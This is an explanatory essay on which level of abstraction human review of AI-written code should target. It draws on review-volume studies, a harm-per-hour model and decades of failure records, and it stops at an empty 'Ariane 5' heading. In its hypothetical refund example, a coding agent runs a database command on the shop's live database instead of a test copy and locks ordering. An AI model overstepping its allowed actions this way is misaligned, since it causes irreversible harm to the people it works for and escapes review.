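# Which level of abstraction human review of AI-written software should target

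## Levels at which AI-written software can be reviewed

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to formal code inspections, meetings with fixed roles such as moderator and reviewer. Today's version is lighter. A colleague looks at the changed lines on a page, comments on some of them, and accepts or rejects the change. Teams do this to find mistakes, spread knowledge of the code, and share ownership of it.

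People can review all the code only as long as they can read it about as fast as it arrives. Coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit changes with little step-by-step direction, now write more than the people responsible for it can read. Those people have to choose what to review, and one way to describe their options is by level of abstraction, meaning how much detail a description of software leaves out. The levels range from a sentence about what a feature is for, which leaves out nearly everything, to a line of code, which leaves out very little. The level at which an hour of review prevents the most harm depends on whether coding agents' serious mistakes are closer to the purpose of a feature or to the lines of code.

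### From a request to a merged change

A person describes a task in a prompt or assigns the agent one of the team's open issues. The agent searches the existing files, often drafts a plan, edits the code, runs it, and tries again when something breaks. These tasks have grown longer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, including requests that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. The share of individual users who submitted at least one rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, which leaves little time to watch any of them.

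*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RACER, an agent that Meta uses for routine maintenance. RACER starts from a prepared prompt with the instructions and limits for one kind of change, such as removing code that no longer runs. It makes the change in a sandbox, an isolated environment, runs its verification steps there, and submits a diff, the set of lines the change adds and removes. Developers comment on the diff and RACER revises it. At the time of the study, about 3,000 of its diffs entered Meta's code each week, 59% of them without human revisions.

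Most teams outside Meta call the submitted package a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before someone merges it into the project. Automatic checks look for defects first. They include tests, type checkers (which confirm that each value is of the right kind) and static analysis (which looks for suspicious patterns without running the program). Some teams add an AI reviewer, a language model that reads the change and comments on it, approves it or rejects it. Then a person decides whether to accept the change. After the merge, a company like Meta releases the change in stages, watches the logs and rolls it back if problems appear.

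A person can step in well before the agent produces a diff, by correcting the request, reading the plan, or deciding in advance which commands the agent may run without asking. A mistake that one sentence could correct in the request can require repairs to customers' accounts if no one catches it until after release.

The pull request may not last. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes Delta, a tool from the code-editor company Zed in which developers review and integrate changes in a conversation with the agent, without opening a pull request. Another product, Entire, stores agent-written code together with the prompts and tool actions that produced it. The shift also limits what researchers can learn, since many study review by mining pull requests, which don't contain reviews that take place in a conversation.

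### The levels, and one feature with five mistakes

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to add refunds. The shop's software has an order service, which records what each customer bought, and a payment service, which moves money.

| Level | What it settles | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the organisation wants the software to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down | Customers get back what the shop owes them and no more |
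| Specification | A written statement of what the software must do and must not do | A page of rules on who may claim a refund, when, and how much |
| Architecture | How a system divides into parts, and which part is responsible for what | Which service keeps the record of refunds |
| Interface | The agreement between two parts about the data and calls they exchange | The message in which the order service tells the payment service to refund an amount |
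| Implementation | The lines of code that carry out the specification inside one part | The lines that check the amount before any money moves |

This scale does not include agent actions, which are the things an agent does while working, such as running a command. These actions may leave no trace in the code.

Suppose the agent delivers the feature with one mistake at each level below intent and another in its actions. Each mistake would cause trouble on its own.

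The specification omits partial refunds, so the agent built only full refunds. A customer who bought three shirts for €90 and returns one should get €30, as anyone at the shop would have said if asked. The omission is a defect, which is a mistake in a specification, design or code, whether or not it has caused trouble yet. A reviewer can find it only by comparing the specification or the code with what the shop intended, because the two agree with each other.

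In the architecture, the order service and the payment service each keep their own refund record. The code of each service looks correct when read alone, but the records stop matching when a bank rejects a refund. The payment service then lists the refund as failed while the order service still lists it as complete, so the shop's support staff tell the customer that the money is on its way.

The order service sends amounts across the interface in cents, but the payment service reads them as euros. A €90 refund is sent as 9000, and the customer receives €9,000. A type checker reports no error because both services use an ordinary whole number, and tests that run each service separately pass.

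The implementation should refuse a refund when the amount is greater than the price, but the agent wrote "less than". A refund of exactly €90 on a €90 order still goes through, as it should, but so does a refund of €900. If the specification had mentioned partial refunds, a test would probably have tried a €30 refund, and the developers would have found the mistake when the code refused it.

Last, the agent wrote the right command to add the column that refunds need to the orders table, but ran it on the shop's live database instead of a test copy. The table locked, and the shop could not take orders. This is a failure, an event in which running software does not do what it should. A failure serious enough for the shop to record and investigate is a production incident. The damage came before the review began, and a reviewer could read every line of the diff and find nothing wrong, because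 it contains the correct command in the correct file.

These cases show why anyone counting defects must distinguish a defect's origin from its location. The origin is the level at which a person or agent first made the mistake, and the location is the place in the code where it shows or where a developer repairs it. The confusion of cents and euros originated in the interface, but a developer can repair it by adding a division by 100 to a single line, and a researcher who sorts defects by the repaired line will file it under implementation. Severity, which is how much harm a defect causes if nobody catches it, is separate from both. The reversed comparison is a one-character mistake, but it could cost the shop far more than the missing partial refunds, which would mostly bring complaints.

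Which of these mistakes a reviewer can find depends on what they read. Someone who reads the specification with real customers in mind can notice that partial refunds are missing, but cannot see the reversed comparison. Someone who reads the diff can catch the comparison, and perhaps the cents error if both services appear in the same change, but would have to notice that code is absent to catch the missing partial refunds. The duplicate records are easy to spot in a plan or a diagram, but in a diff they look like two ordinary tables in different files. Reading the specification or the diff does little to prevent the command on the live database. Limits on what the agent may run would have prevented it, and a person watching the session might have.

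### Why reviewers now have to choose

Adams and colleagues write that, until recently, Meta had enough reviewers and good enough tools to keep waiting times acceptable. Then, within one year, significant lines per human-landed (merged) diff rose by 105.9%, and diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. The company attributes more than 80% of the growth in diffs to AI agents. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer now sends out roughly three times as many lines as a year earlier. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and in some large groups thousands of diffs were waiting.

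The Meta evidence comes from one company reporting on itself. The broadest evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. They obtained code, task-list and calendar records from Jellyfish, a company whose product tracks the activity of engineering teams. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at adopting firms with changes at firms that had not yet adopted the tools or never did. This difference-in-differences design assumes that both groups would have followed the same trends without AI. Chen and Stratton defend the assumption by pointing out that security approval, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with growth.

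In the August 2026 version of the paper, which uses data from 718 firms, coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of resolved tasks, meaning work that has reached production, showed no statistically significant increase, and the estimates rule out one above 12%. Chen and Stratton identify code review as the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments.

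A November revision extends the data to August 2026 and covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Chris Woodruff (2026) reports its results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Lines of code now rise by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, while resolved tasks rise by 13.7%, a figure Chen and Stratton treat as borderline. The time from submission to approval grows by 56.1%. Changes wait longer for a reviewer to begin, and reading them then takes 58.5% longer. Firms also put an estimated 22.7% less labour into coding and 43.4% more into review.

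Woodruff had claimed days earlier that most teams under this pressure start approving code with little scrutiny. He withdrew the claim after reading the paper, because reviewers at these firms had slowed down and commented more, and bug reports per developer had not risen significantly. He still cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the number of bug reports is a poor measure of outages.

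Other data look less reassuring. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* cites a comparison by Faros AI, another analytics vendor, of periods of low and high AI adoption within its customers' organisations. In the high-adoption periods, 31.3% more pull requests were merged without review. Both findings can be true, because reviewers may read some changes more closely while more changes go unreviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source projects for AI research. The amount of code submitted by regular contributors to these projects rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026, while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines declined. Newman and colleagues describe a mid-sized company whose management ordered a doubling of output with AI. The review load rose accordingly, and AI review largely replaced human review.

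These studies all measure how much reviewers have to read and how long they take, but none separates time spent checking comparisons from time spent arguing about which service should own the refund record. The growth in volume therefore explains why people must choose a level to review, but not which level they should choose.

### Three positions on what people should read

Newman and colleagues observe that much of the debate comes from vendors, standards bodies and social media anecdotes. Several of the people quoted below sell something whose value depends on which level people should review.

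In *How to Kill the Code Review*, Ankit Jain argues that people should stop reading diffs and instead review specifications, plans, constraints and acceptance criteria (the conditions a finished change must meet). Jain runs Aviator, which builds infrastructure for teams working with AI. He says teams with high AI adoption merge 98% more pull requests and spend 91% longer on review, figures that *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) attributes to a 2025 Faros AI study of more than 10,000 developers. He adds that reviewers were already skimming 500-line diffs when people wrote all the code, and that a second agent reviewing the code would have the same blind spots as the agent that wrote it.

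Jain's stronger argument is that human judgement is most valuable before any code exists, when the open question is whether the team is solving the right problem under the right constraints. He wants people to write down what counts as correct and programs to test the code against it. The tests must come from this specification and exist before the code does, because an agent that writes both can test the wrong things. He would also have several agents attempt the same task, set one agent to break another's work, and give each agent access only to the files its task requires. A person would review any change to login code or database structure, however confident the agent was. In the refund example, this last rule could have stopped the command on the live database if it had covered commands as well as code.

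Others go further than Jain or reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. The software company StrongDM forbids human review of code in the instructions it gives its agents. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents are now good enough to replace human inspection. It cites SWE-bench, a test built from real problems in open-source projects, on which the best score rose from under 2% to more than 70% in about two years. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* argues more modestly that tight specifications lead agents to write less code with fewer defects, which leaves less to review. Practice has moved in the same direction, with 71% of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed saying that their reviews now focus more on design and intent.

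OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a version of Linux, are among those who want people to keep reading the code. According to Newman and colleagues, both organisations' guidelines require human review of every pull request, citing security and human responsibility. A reader who replied to Jain thought that advocates of specifications underestimate how hard it is to write a full one, since mathematicians use symbols because the same content in words is tedious, and words carry ambiguities that code does not. On this view, a specification complete enough to replace the code would be about as long and as hard to check. Even the editor who published Jain's essay, and who had just released an AI review tool, wrote that he was not yet ready to stop reading code.

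Chen and Stratton find that many more pull requests come in, but only a little more finished software goes out, and bug reports stay level. Woodruff infers that reviewers are catching bad changes and sending them back. On this reading, the slow step is a safeguard. It is also hard to expand, because people already familiar with the code do 82.8% of reviews, and new hires lack that familiarity. Woodruff worries that firms have an incentive to remove the safeguard. In a simulation from the November revision, software output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Managers who see those numbers can help reviewers read faster, through smaller changes and better tests, or they can approve more changes automatically, and approval times alone would not show which they had done.

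A third camp would allocate human attention by risk. Adams and colleagues hold that having people read most diffs no longer scales at Meta, and that scarce attention should go to changes where human judgement and accountability matter most. The company already lets an automated system approve and merge many low-risk diffs. Deleting unused code and altering a login check may involve the same number of lines, but a team can often tell which is riskier before anyone reads either closely. The engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, applies similar reasoning to teams, arguing that someone coding alone on a program nobody uses yet should review differently from a group maintaining a decade-old product.

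Sorting by risk can be combined with either of the other views. Jain's rule about login code is a small example of sorting by risk. The method helps a team choose which changes a person should review, but not what that person should read in each change. Any shop would rank the refund feature as high-risk because it moves money, but the reviewer would still have to decide how to divide the hour between the page of rules and the code.

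## Calculating where an hour of review prevents the most harm

Even if most serious errors are architectural, the reviewer of the shop's refund feature might prevent more harm by spending an hour on the lines of code, because the harm prevented also depends on how quickly reading finds the errors. If architectural errors could cause 30 units of harm, and a reviewer needs two hours to find the errors behind a tenth of it, an hour on the architecture prevents 1.5 units. If errors in the lines could cause only 10 units, but a reviewer finds those behind half of it in an hour, that hour prevents 5. An hour of reading prevents no harm from a mistake that reading cannot reveal, such as the command the agent ran on the live database, however serious the mistake is.

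### A formula for one level

A simple formula brings in the missing quantities:

harm prevented per hour = n × s × (1 − a) × d / t

The table explains the symbols and gives values for a refund change of 5,000 lines. The values are invented and only illustrate how the quantities interact. One unit of harm is the amount that an ordinary mistake in one line causes if nobody catches it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Lines | Specification |
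|---|---|---|---|
| n | Number of errors at this level | 20 | 2 |
| s | Mean severity, in units of harm | 1 | 10 |
| a | Share that automatic checks catch | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| d | Share of the remainder that a person finds | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| t | Hours the person spends | 12.5 | 1 |

Reading the lines of code prevents 20 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2 units of harm in 12.5 hours, or 0.16 per hour. Reading the specification prevents 2 × 10 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 5.4 units in one hour. Both levels start with 20 units at risk, but reading the specification prevents 34 times as much harm per hour because it is short and automatic checks miss most of its errors. Tests usually compare the code with the specification, so they seldom reveal what the specification leaves out.

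*A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) gives a fuller version of this calculation. For each fault, it multiplies the chance that the fault causes a failure in use, the chance that a given technique finds it, and the cost of the failure, then adds up the results. When a team uses several techniques in a row, a later one gets credit only for faults that the earlier ones missed, which is the purpose of (1 − a) in the simpler formula.

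Wagner also tested which inputs most affect return on investment, using a model program of 1,000 lines with 10 to 15 faults and seven techniques, from requirements inspection to system testing. The type of document that contained a fault explained 47% of the variation by itself. The effort spent came next, at 12%. Wagner suggests that document type ranked so high partly because he had no data on how faults divide among requirements, designs and code, so he treated every type as equally likely. He also lacked data on the harm that failures do to customers, so he left it out. His result is a good argument for measuring errors by level, but it does not show which level has the worst ones.

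### One severe error among the lines

Now suppose one of the 20 line errors causes 200 units of harm and escapes every automatic check. The reversed comparison could be such an error, since it lets customers claim €900 on a €90 order. A person who reads all 5,000 lines has an even chance of finding it, which prevents 100 units of harm on average, and the 19 ordinary errors add 1.9. Reading every line then prevents about 8.2 units per hour, more than the 5.4 prevented by reviewing the specification.

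A team that knew only the averages would miss this. The mean severity of the 20 errors is now 10.95 units, and automatic checks catch 76% of them. With those averages, the formula gives 2.1 units per hour and still ranks the specification first, because the averages don't show that the worst error is one the checks miss. Adding up the harm error by error, as Wagner does, avoids the problem but requires knowing which severe errors get past the checks.

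Severity can be at least this uneven in real software. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) cites an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. The paper does not report the level at which those defects originated, and the figure describes software written by people decades ago. Still, it is a reason to distrust any ranking of levels by the number of errors or by the harm a typical error does.

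The reviewer can look for the severe error without reading all 5,000 lines. Suppose a risk score, a program's estimate of how dangerous each part of a change is, has a 0.6 probability of placing the error among the riskiest 500 lines. Reading those lines at the same pace takes 1.25 hours and prevents an expected 0.6 × 200 × 0.5 = 60 units of harm, or about 48 per hour. A score no better than chance would include the error only a tenth of the time, so reading its 500 lines would prevent about 8 units per hour, the same as reading everything. Most of the advantage therefore depends on the 0.6 probability, which real scores may or may not achieve.

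These figures also assume that the change contains a severe line error, which reviewers can't know in advance. With a good risk score, reading the riskiest 500 lines still prevents more harm than reading the specification if at least about one change in nine contains such an error. Reading every line prevents more harm than reading the specification only if at least about two in three do.

*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes a different measure of agents' work: the number of "production-qualified changes" per reviewer-hour. A change qualifies when it has passed every test, review and security check that its type requires. With this measure, a team could see whether its agents use up too much review time. But each qualified change counts as one, so a refund feature with an undetected 200-unit error adds as much to the total as a harmless change. Bhati allows for weights based on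 severity or risk, and the example suggests that a team would need them to decide what to read.

### Diminishing returns

The 4,500 lines left after the riskiest 500 contain the severe error with a probability of 0.4 and take 11.25 hours to read. Reading them prevents about 3.7 units per hour on average, which is less than the first hour on the specification prevents. The best plan in this example is therefore to read the riskiest lines first, then the specification, and then the remaining code if there is time. A team that first chose a level and then read all of it would prevent less harm.

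Returns also fall as a reviewer keeps reading the same document. If each hour spent on the specification prevents 30% of the remaining harm, the first hour prevents 5.4 units, the second 3.8 and the third 2.6. Wagner proposes a curve of this kind, arguing that reviewers find the obvious faults first and the rest take more effort.

He had too little data to confirm that shape and considers others. A review might find faults at a steady rate, because each page is new. For a static analysis tool the curve may be flat, since running the tool longer does not help it find a pattern it cannot recognise. Detection might also start slowly and then speed up, which seems plausible for a reviewer who must first understand unfamiliar code. Such a reviewer, spending fifteen minutes on each of four levels, could run out of time at each one before finding much.

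### When a corrected specification helps

The figure of 5.4 units holds only if every correction to the specification reaches the working code. If the reviewer adds partial refunds to the page of rules and the agent builds them but leaves the reversed comparison in place, the code will still refuse a €30 refund. If corrections reach the working code only half the time, the hour of review prevents 2.7 units.

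Something therefore has to check the code against the corrected page. Boehm (1983) argues in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* that testing is impossible without a good requirements specification, because there is nothing to test against. He also calls for reviews and audits to verify that the finished product performs as specified. Tests can also expose some higher-level mistakes indirectly. Wagner (2006) notes in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* that a functional test cannot find a defect in a design document, but it may find the resulting defect in the code.

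The levels are therefore less separate than the formula implies. A test of partial refunds, written from the corrected page, would also expose the reversed comparison. If that comparison causes 200 units of harm, the test prevents more harm than 12.5 hours of reading, which had only an even chance of finding the error. The formula doesn't count this benefit toward the hour spent on the specification, so it underestimates the value of specification review when tests are written from the specification. If nothing checks that the code conforms to the specification, the formula overestimates that value instead.

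### Do early errors cost a hundred times more to fix later?

The example gave each specification error ten times the severity of an ordinary line error. The traditional argument for such a gap is that early mistakes become far more expensive to repair as a project goes on. Boehm argued this from data collected at IBM, Bell Labs, the engineering company TRW and the telephone company GTE. A mistake in the requirements spreads into the design, code, documentation and training material, and correcting it late means reworking and retesting all of them. He concluded that the most important rule for reliable software was to "get the errors out early."

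The best-known version of the claim puts the increase in repair cost at a hundredfold. For requirements defects that reach users, McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, repeats a range of 50 to 200 times from a 1988 paper by Boehm and Philip Papaccio. Boehm was more careful than many who cite him. His 1983 chart has a separate curve for smaller projects, and in 2001 he and Basili wrote that repair after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive, but closer to 5 times for small, noncritical systems. They also wrote that good architecture lowers the ratio even in large systems by confining most repairs to small modules.

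*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the claim to its sources and then tested it on new data. Nearly every citation it found led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. A table in a 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples. Some of the real evidence also conflicted. Experts from Toshiba and IBM had reported ratios above 100 for large projects without publishing the data, while NASA's Johnson Space Center found that certain noncritical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

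The new data came from 171 projects between 2006 and 2014 that used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers time their work and log each defect, including the phases in which it was introduced and removed. Menzies and colleagues compared how long defects introduced in the same phase took to resolve, depending on when developers found them. Requirements defects took a median of 13 minutes when found in requirements review, 10 in unit testing, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. The slowest tenth took at least 42 minutes in requirements review and 126 in system testing. The data showed nothing close to a hundredfold rise.

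These results do not show that fixing errors later takes no extra time, however. Menzies and colleagues counted a difference only if it passed a test at 99% confidence and was more than a small effect. Only one comparison qualified, in which errors from planning took 24 minutes to fix in unit testing, against 8 in requirements review. Fix times varied widely within each phase, so a real twofold or threefold increase for requirements defects could easily have failed that test. The projects were also small, with a median of six people and 61 days, and the records stop before delivery. The lack of post-delivery records weakens the study less than it may seem, because Boehm's chart shows costs on large projects rising a hundredfold before delivery.

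Some readers took the result as a refutation of Boehm's curve. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2021) concluded that the curve was wrong, although its writer had taught it for over twenty years. The Shape of Code's *increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) found a milder relationship in 7,000 defects from one project. Fix time grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between making a mistake and finding it, so a delay of four phases about doubled the time compared with a delay of one.

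In *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, Langenfeld, Post and Podelski found a steeper rise in a Bosch project on a power converter for hybrid cars. Requirements defects took an average of 3.4 hours to fix when engineers found them during further work on the requirements, and 22.7 hours when they found them in vehicle tests. Seven of the defects were wrong signs or reversed comparisons, much like the shop's but written into the requirements, and these took an average of 8 hours each to fix. The averages come from only 76 defects in one project, whose requirements also governed hardware. The nearly sevenfold rise there is compatible with a small rise in web portals and banking software, where a late correction may mean editing a few files.

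If severity measured only repair cost, an hour on the specification in the refund example would prevent 54 units at Boehm's hundredfold ratio, about 1.4 at the 2.5-fold rise that Menzies and colleagues recorded between requirements review and integration testing, and 0.54 with no rise at all. All three figures exceed the 0.16 from reading lines with only ordinary errors, so in that case the dispute over the ratio doesn't change which review should come first. But when a severe error may be among the riskiest 500 lines, the specification comes first only if the ratio is close to a hundredfold.

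Repair is also only part of the harm. Wagner counts the cost of fixing a fault in use separately from the fault's effects, such as compensation and lost customers. The studies of late repair measure only the cost of fixing, and none of them measured repairs by coding agents. An agent that can rewrite both of the shop's services in an afternoon might make late repairs cheap at every level, but it would not recover the €900 refunds the shop had already paid on €90 orders.

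## Failure records of software written by people

The refund calculation used invented values for the number of errors at each level and the harm they cause. Engineers have kept failure records since at least the 1970s, for spacecraft, telephone exchanges and later cloud services. People wrote all of this software, so the records are a dated baseline and not evidence about coding agents. Some researchers traced most of the serious errors to requirements and interfaces, while others traced them to the code. They disagree partly because they sorted the defects differently.

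### Sorting defects by type

Developers who fix a defect know what they changed, but often have to guess why someone made the mistake. Orthogonal Defect Classification, which Ram Chillarege and colleagues at IBM published in 1992, therefore has developers assign each defect one of eight types according to what the fix changes, and note whether something was missing or wrong. "Orthogonal" means that the types do not overlap. The developer or tester also records the trigger, which is the condition that exposed the defect, such as heavy load or an unusual order of inputs.

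| Type | What the repair changes | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A significant capability, usually together with the design | Adding partial refunds, or keeping one refund record instead of two |
| Interface | How one part calls another or passes data to it | Making both services use cents |
| Checking | How the program validates a value before using it | Correcting the reversed comparison |

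The other five types cover assigned values, algorithms, timing, documentation and the assembly of a release. The command run on the live database has no type because there is no code to repair.

A manager can learn a good deal from the tally. For instance, many function defects in late testing suggest that design reviews are missing problems. But a defect's type depends on how it was repaired, so the tally can obscure where the error came from. A developer who repairs the cents error with a division may well record it as an algorithm defect.

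According to *Hewlett-Packard's Fault Classification* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998), Hewlett-Packard's developers chose three descriptors for each defect: where it entered the product (its origin), what type it was, and whether the information was missing, unclear, wrong, changed or open to improvement. This keeps a defect's origin separate from its location, provided the developer investigates far enough to know the origin.

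### Evidence for requirements and interfaces

The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarises a study by Lutz (1993) that investigated the causes of errors further than most studies do. She examined 87 errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo, all found during integration and system testing, that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each, she asked what was wrong in the program, what human error had led to it, and what weakness in the development process had made that human error likely.

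About half the errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were functions that existed but behaved incorrectly. The rest were omitted operations, wrong values in conditions or limits, and faulty interactions with other components. Lutz found that the underlying human error was mainly developers misunderstanding the requirements, although most of the errors could have been classed as implementation errors based on the faulty behavior alone. Interface errors came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, and seldom from within a team.

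Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements. Lutz concluded that safety-related errors tend to begin in inadequate requirements, while other errors more often begin in design. Individual lines of code still mattered, since 73% of the errors in conditions and limits were safety-related, and many of those were caused by a single wrong value. A reviewer could have found such an error by reading the code, but only with a specification that stated the right value.

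A smaller study from the same period had similar findings. It Will Never Work in Theory's *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022) reports that Nakajo, in a 1991 study of only four products, traced two major error patterns to misunderstood hardware or software interfaces and two more to misconceptions about what a system or module should do.

The largest figures for interface defects come from Dewayne Perry and colleagues. Perry and Evangelist attributed 68% of the defects in a large real-time system to interfaces. For *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (1992), Perry and Stieg then surveyed the developers who had closed defect reports for one release of an AT&T system with more than a million lines of code. The survey asked them to choose among 22 defect types, and about two-thirds replied. Interface defects accounted for 49% of the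 design and coding defects and 56% of the effort spent fixing those defects.

Perry and Stieg defined an interface defect broadly, as any defect involving structures outside a module that the module uses. They therefore also counted race conditions (errors in the timing of access to shared data) and defects in error handling and resource allocation. Without those three types, and without defects in data structures and the version-control system, the share falls from 49% to about 36%. Mistakes in how parts fit together still make up a large share, but a reviewer could have found some of the excluded defects by reading one module carefully.

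Perry and Stieg also asked developers what would have prevented each defect, which bears more directly on where to direct review. For unexpected dependencies between parts, 29% of the answers were walk-throughs, in which developers trace how an application's processes and data interact. Another 28% were better templates for requirements and design documents, and only 5% were stricter enforcement of code inspection and static analysis. For low-level logic defects, such as a loop that ends at the wrong point, 41% of the answers were stricter enforcement. Developers fixed 59% of the low-level logic defects in less than a day, but 38% of the unexpected dependencies took six days or more. The developers answered from memory one to nine months after the repairs, and management did not allow anyone to check their answers.

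Modern cloud systems have many more interfaces than AT&T's switching software. Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, studied 120 failures in the interactions between widely used open-source data systems. In such a failure, each system may work as its developers intended, but one relies on something the other does not provide. About half the cases concerned data passing between systems, as in the shop's confusion of cents and euros. Most of the others concerned configuration and monitoring, and the smallest group concerned how one system directs another's work. The study included only interaction failures, so it cannot show how common they are among all outages.

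Two lost spacecraft show why the specification and the interface call for different reviews. Mariner 1 veered off course after launch in 1962, and the range safety officer destroyed it. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) traces the loss to an equation that someone had copied incorrectly by hand into the guidance program's specification. Checking the code against that specification would not have revealed the mistake, because even a formal proof that code matches its specification does not show that the specification is correct.

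*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) explains that the Mars Climate Orbiter burned up in the Martian atmosphere in 1999 because some of its software used English units where metric ones were needed. Dr. Dobb's quotes the investigation board's finding that engineers had developed an interface specification but had not properly used it in developing and testing the ground software. Reading the specification alone would not have revealed the error. Finding it required comparing the specification with the code on both sides or running the two sides together, and the board found no sign of complete end-to-end testing.

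### Evidence for the code

Implementation faults are more prominent in the records of a later NASA mission. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova (2012), in *Exploring the missing link*, analysed almost ten years of records on 1,257 failures, including potential failures that engineers had prevented, in 21 large components with more than 8,000 files. The mission's analysts had selected one root cause for each failure from a list. If a coding error followed from a missing requirement, they counted it as a requirements fault, a rule that favoured the upper levels.

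Even so, coding faults caused roughly a third of the failures, about as many as requirements faults. Integration faults caused about a fifth, and design faults only about 6%. The low design figure may understate architectural mistakes, because the mission had no detailed design documents and developers sometimes made design decisions while writing code. An analyst could easily have classified a mistake in one of those decisions as a coding fault.

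Coding faults caused a larger share of the worst failures than of failures overall. *Software Faults, Failures, and Fixes* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill, 2016) covers 2,500 records from the same mission. Fewer than 9% concerned safety-critical failures, and coding faults caused almost half of those. Coding faults also caused 53% of the failures that occurred in orbit. The in-orbit figure is based on few cases, since the 2012 study had only 42 such failures, but both results are evidence against the idea that coding faults are mostly minor.

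Requirements faults may have been rare in orbit because people had worked hard to find them on the ground, so their rarity does not show that NASA should have spent less time on requirements. Engineers resolved 59% of the failures caused by requirements faults by changing only the requirements documents. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova take this to suggest that engineers caught most of these faults before anyone had written the corresponding code. The mission's analysis activities also found more defects than testing did for every type except coding faults, of which testing found 50% and analysis 39%.

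Failures in cloud software are stronger evidence for reviewing the code. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined a random sample of 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Such systems spread data or computation over many machines, so their developers write a lot of code to handle machines or disks that stop responding. In 48 of the failures, all or most users lost access to the system. Yuan and colleagues traced 92% of these catastrophic failures to incorrect handling of non-fatal errors that the software had already detected and reported.

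Many of the mistakes were simple. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error handler was empty, only wrote to a log, shut down the system in response to too broad a class of errors, or contained a note such as "TODO" where the handling should have been. A reader can notice these mistakes without knowing the system. In another 23%, the defect was specific to the system, but any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed it. Another 34% involved more complicated mistakes.

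A program can search for empty handlers, so these results don't show that people should read every line. Yuan and colleagues wrote such a program and estimated that using it would have prevented more than 30% of the catastrophic failures. In the formula for harm prevented per hour, such errors have a high severity but can also have a high *a*, the share that automatic checks catch. Human readers would add most on the complicated 34%, if they could find those errors.

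An error handler may belong to more than the implementation. Perry and Stieg counted error handling as an interface problem, because one part reports a failure and another has to respond. By that definition, many of the defects that Yuan and colleagues found in code would count as interface problems. If nobody decided what the system should do when a disk fails, an empty handler for that failure began as an omission in the specification.

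The same ambiguity affects *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, in which NASA's Lorraine Prokop sorted 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. A NASA bulletin on the data attributes 40% of them to absent code, which covers missing requirements or capabilities and an inability to handle unanticipated situations. But NASA (2024) also states that the incidents are sorted by how the software behaved, not by why someone programmed it that way. The 40% therefore measures what was missing in operation, and the specification may have already called for some of the missing code.

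### Configuration and operation

Some serious failures begin outside the specification and the program's code. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) studied 152 high-severity incidents in Microsoft Teams, a meeting and messaging service. About 40% came from defects in code or configuration, the settings that adapt a program to where it runs. The other 60% came from infrastructure, deployment and the services Teams depends on. Engineers ended nearly 80% of the incidents without first correcting code or configuration, for example by undoing a release or moving traffic elsewhere.

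The finding also holds outside the cloud. Kuhn (1997) examined failures of the American public telephone network from April 1992 to March 1994 and named human error, acts of nature and overloads as the major sources. The human errors included those of the telephone companies' own staff, who were doing the kind of work a coding agent does when it changes a setting or runs a command on a live system. Even a thorough review of the specification and the code at both companies could have missed most of these causes.

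For the refund feature, the shop should therefore also look at how the agent releases the change. Configuration is especially easy to underestimate, because a setting can be a single number in a file that nobody thinks of as code.

### Three failures and their origins

Sorting failures by root cause assumes that each failure has a single root cause. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova (2009), in *Common Trends in Software Fault and Failure Data*, examined two large projects and found that several faults, spread through the system, often combined to cause one failure. Three famous cases show what someone classifying such failures has to decide.

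#### Ariane 5

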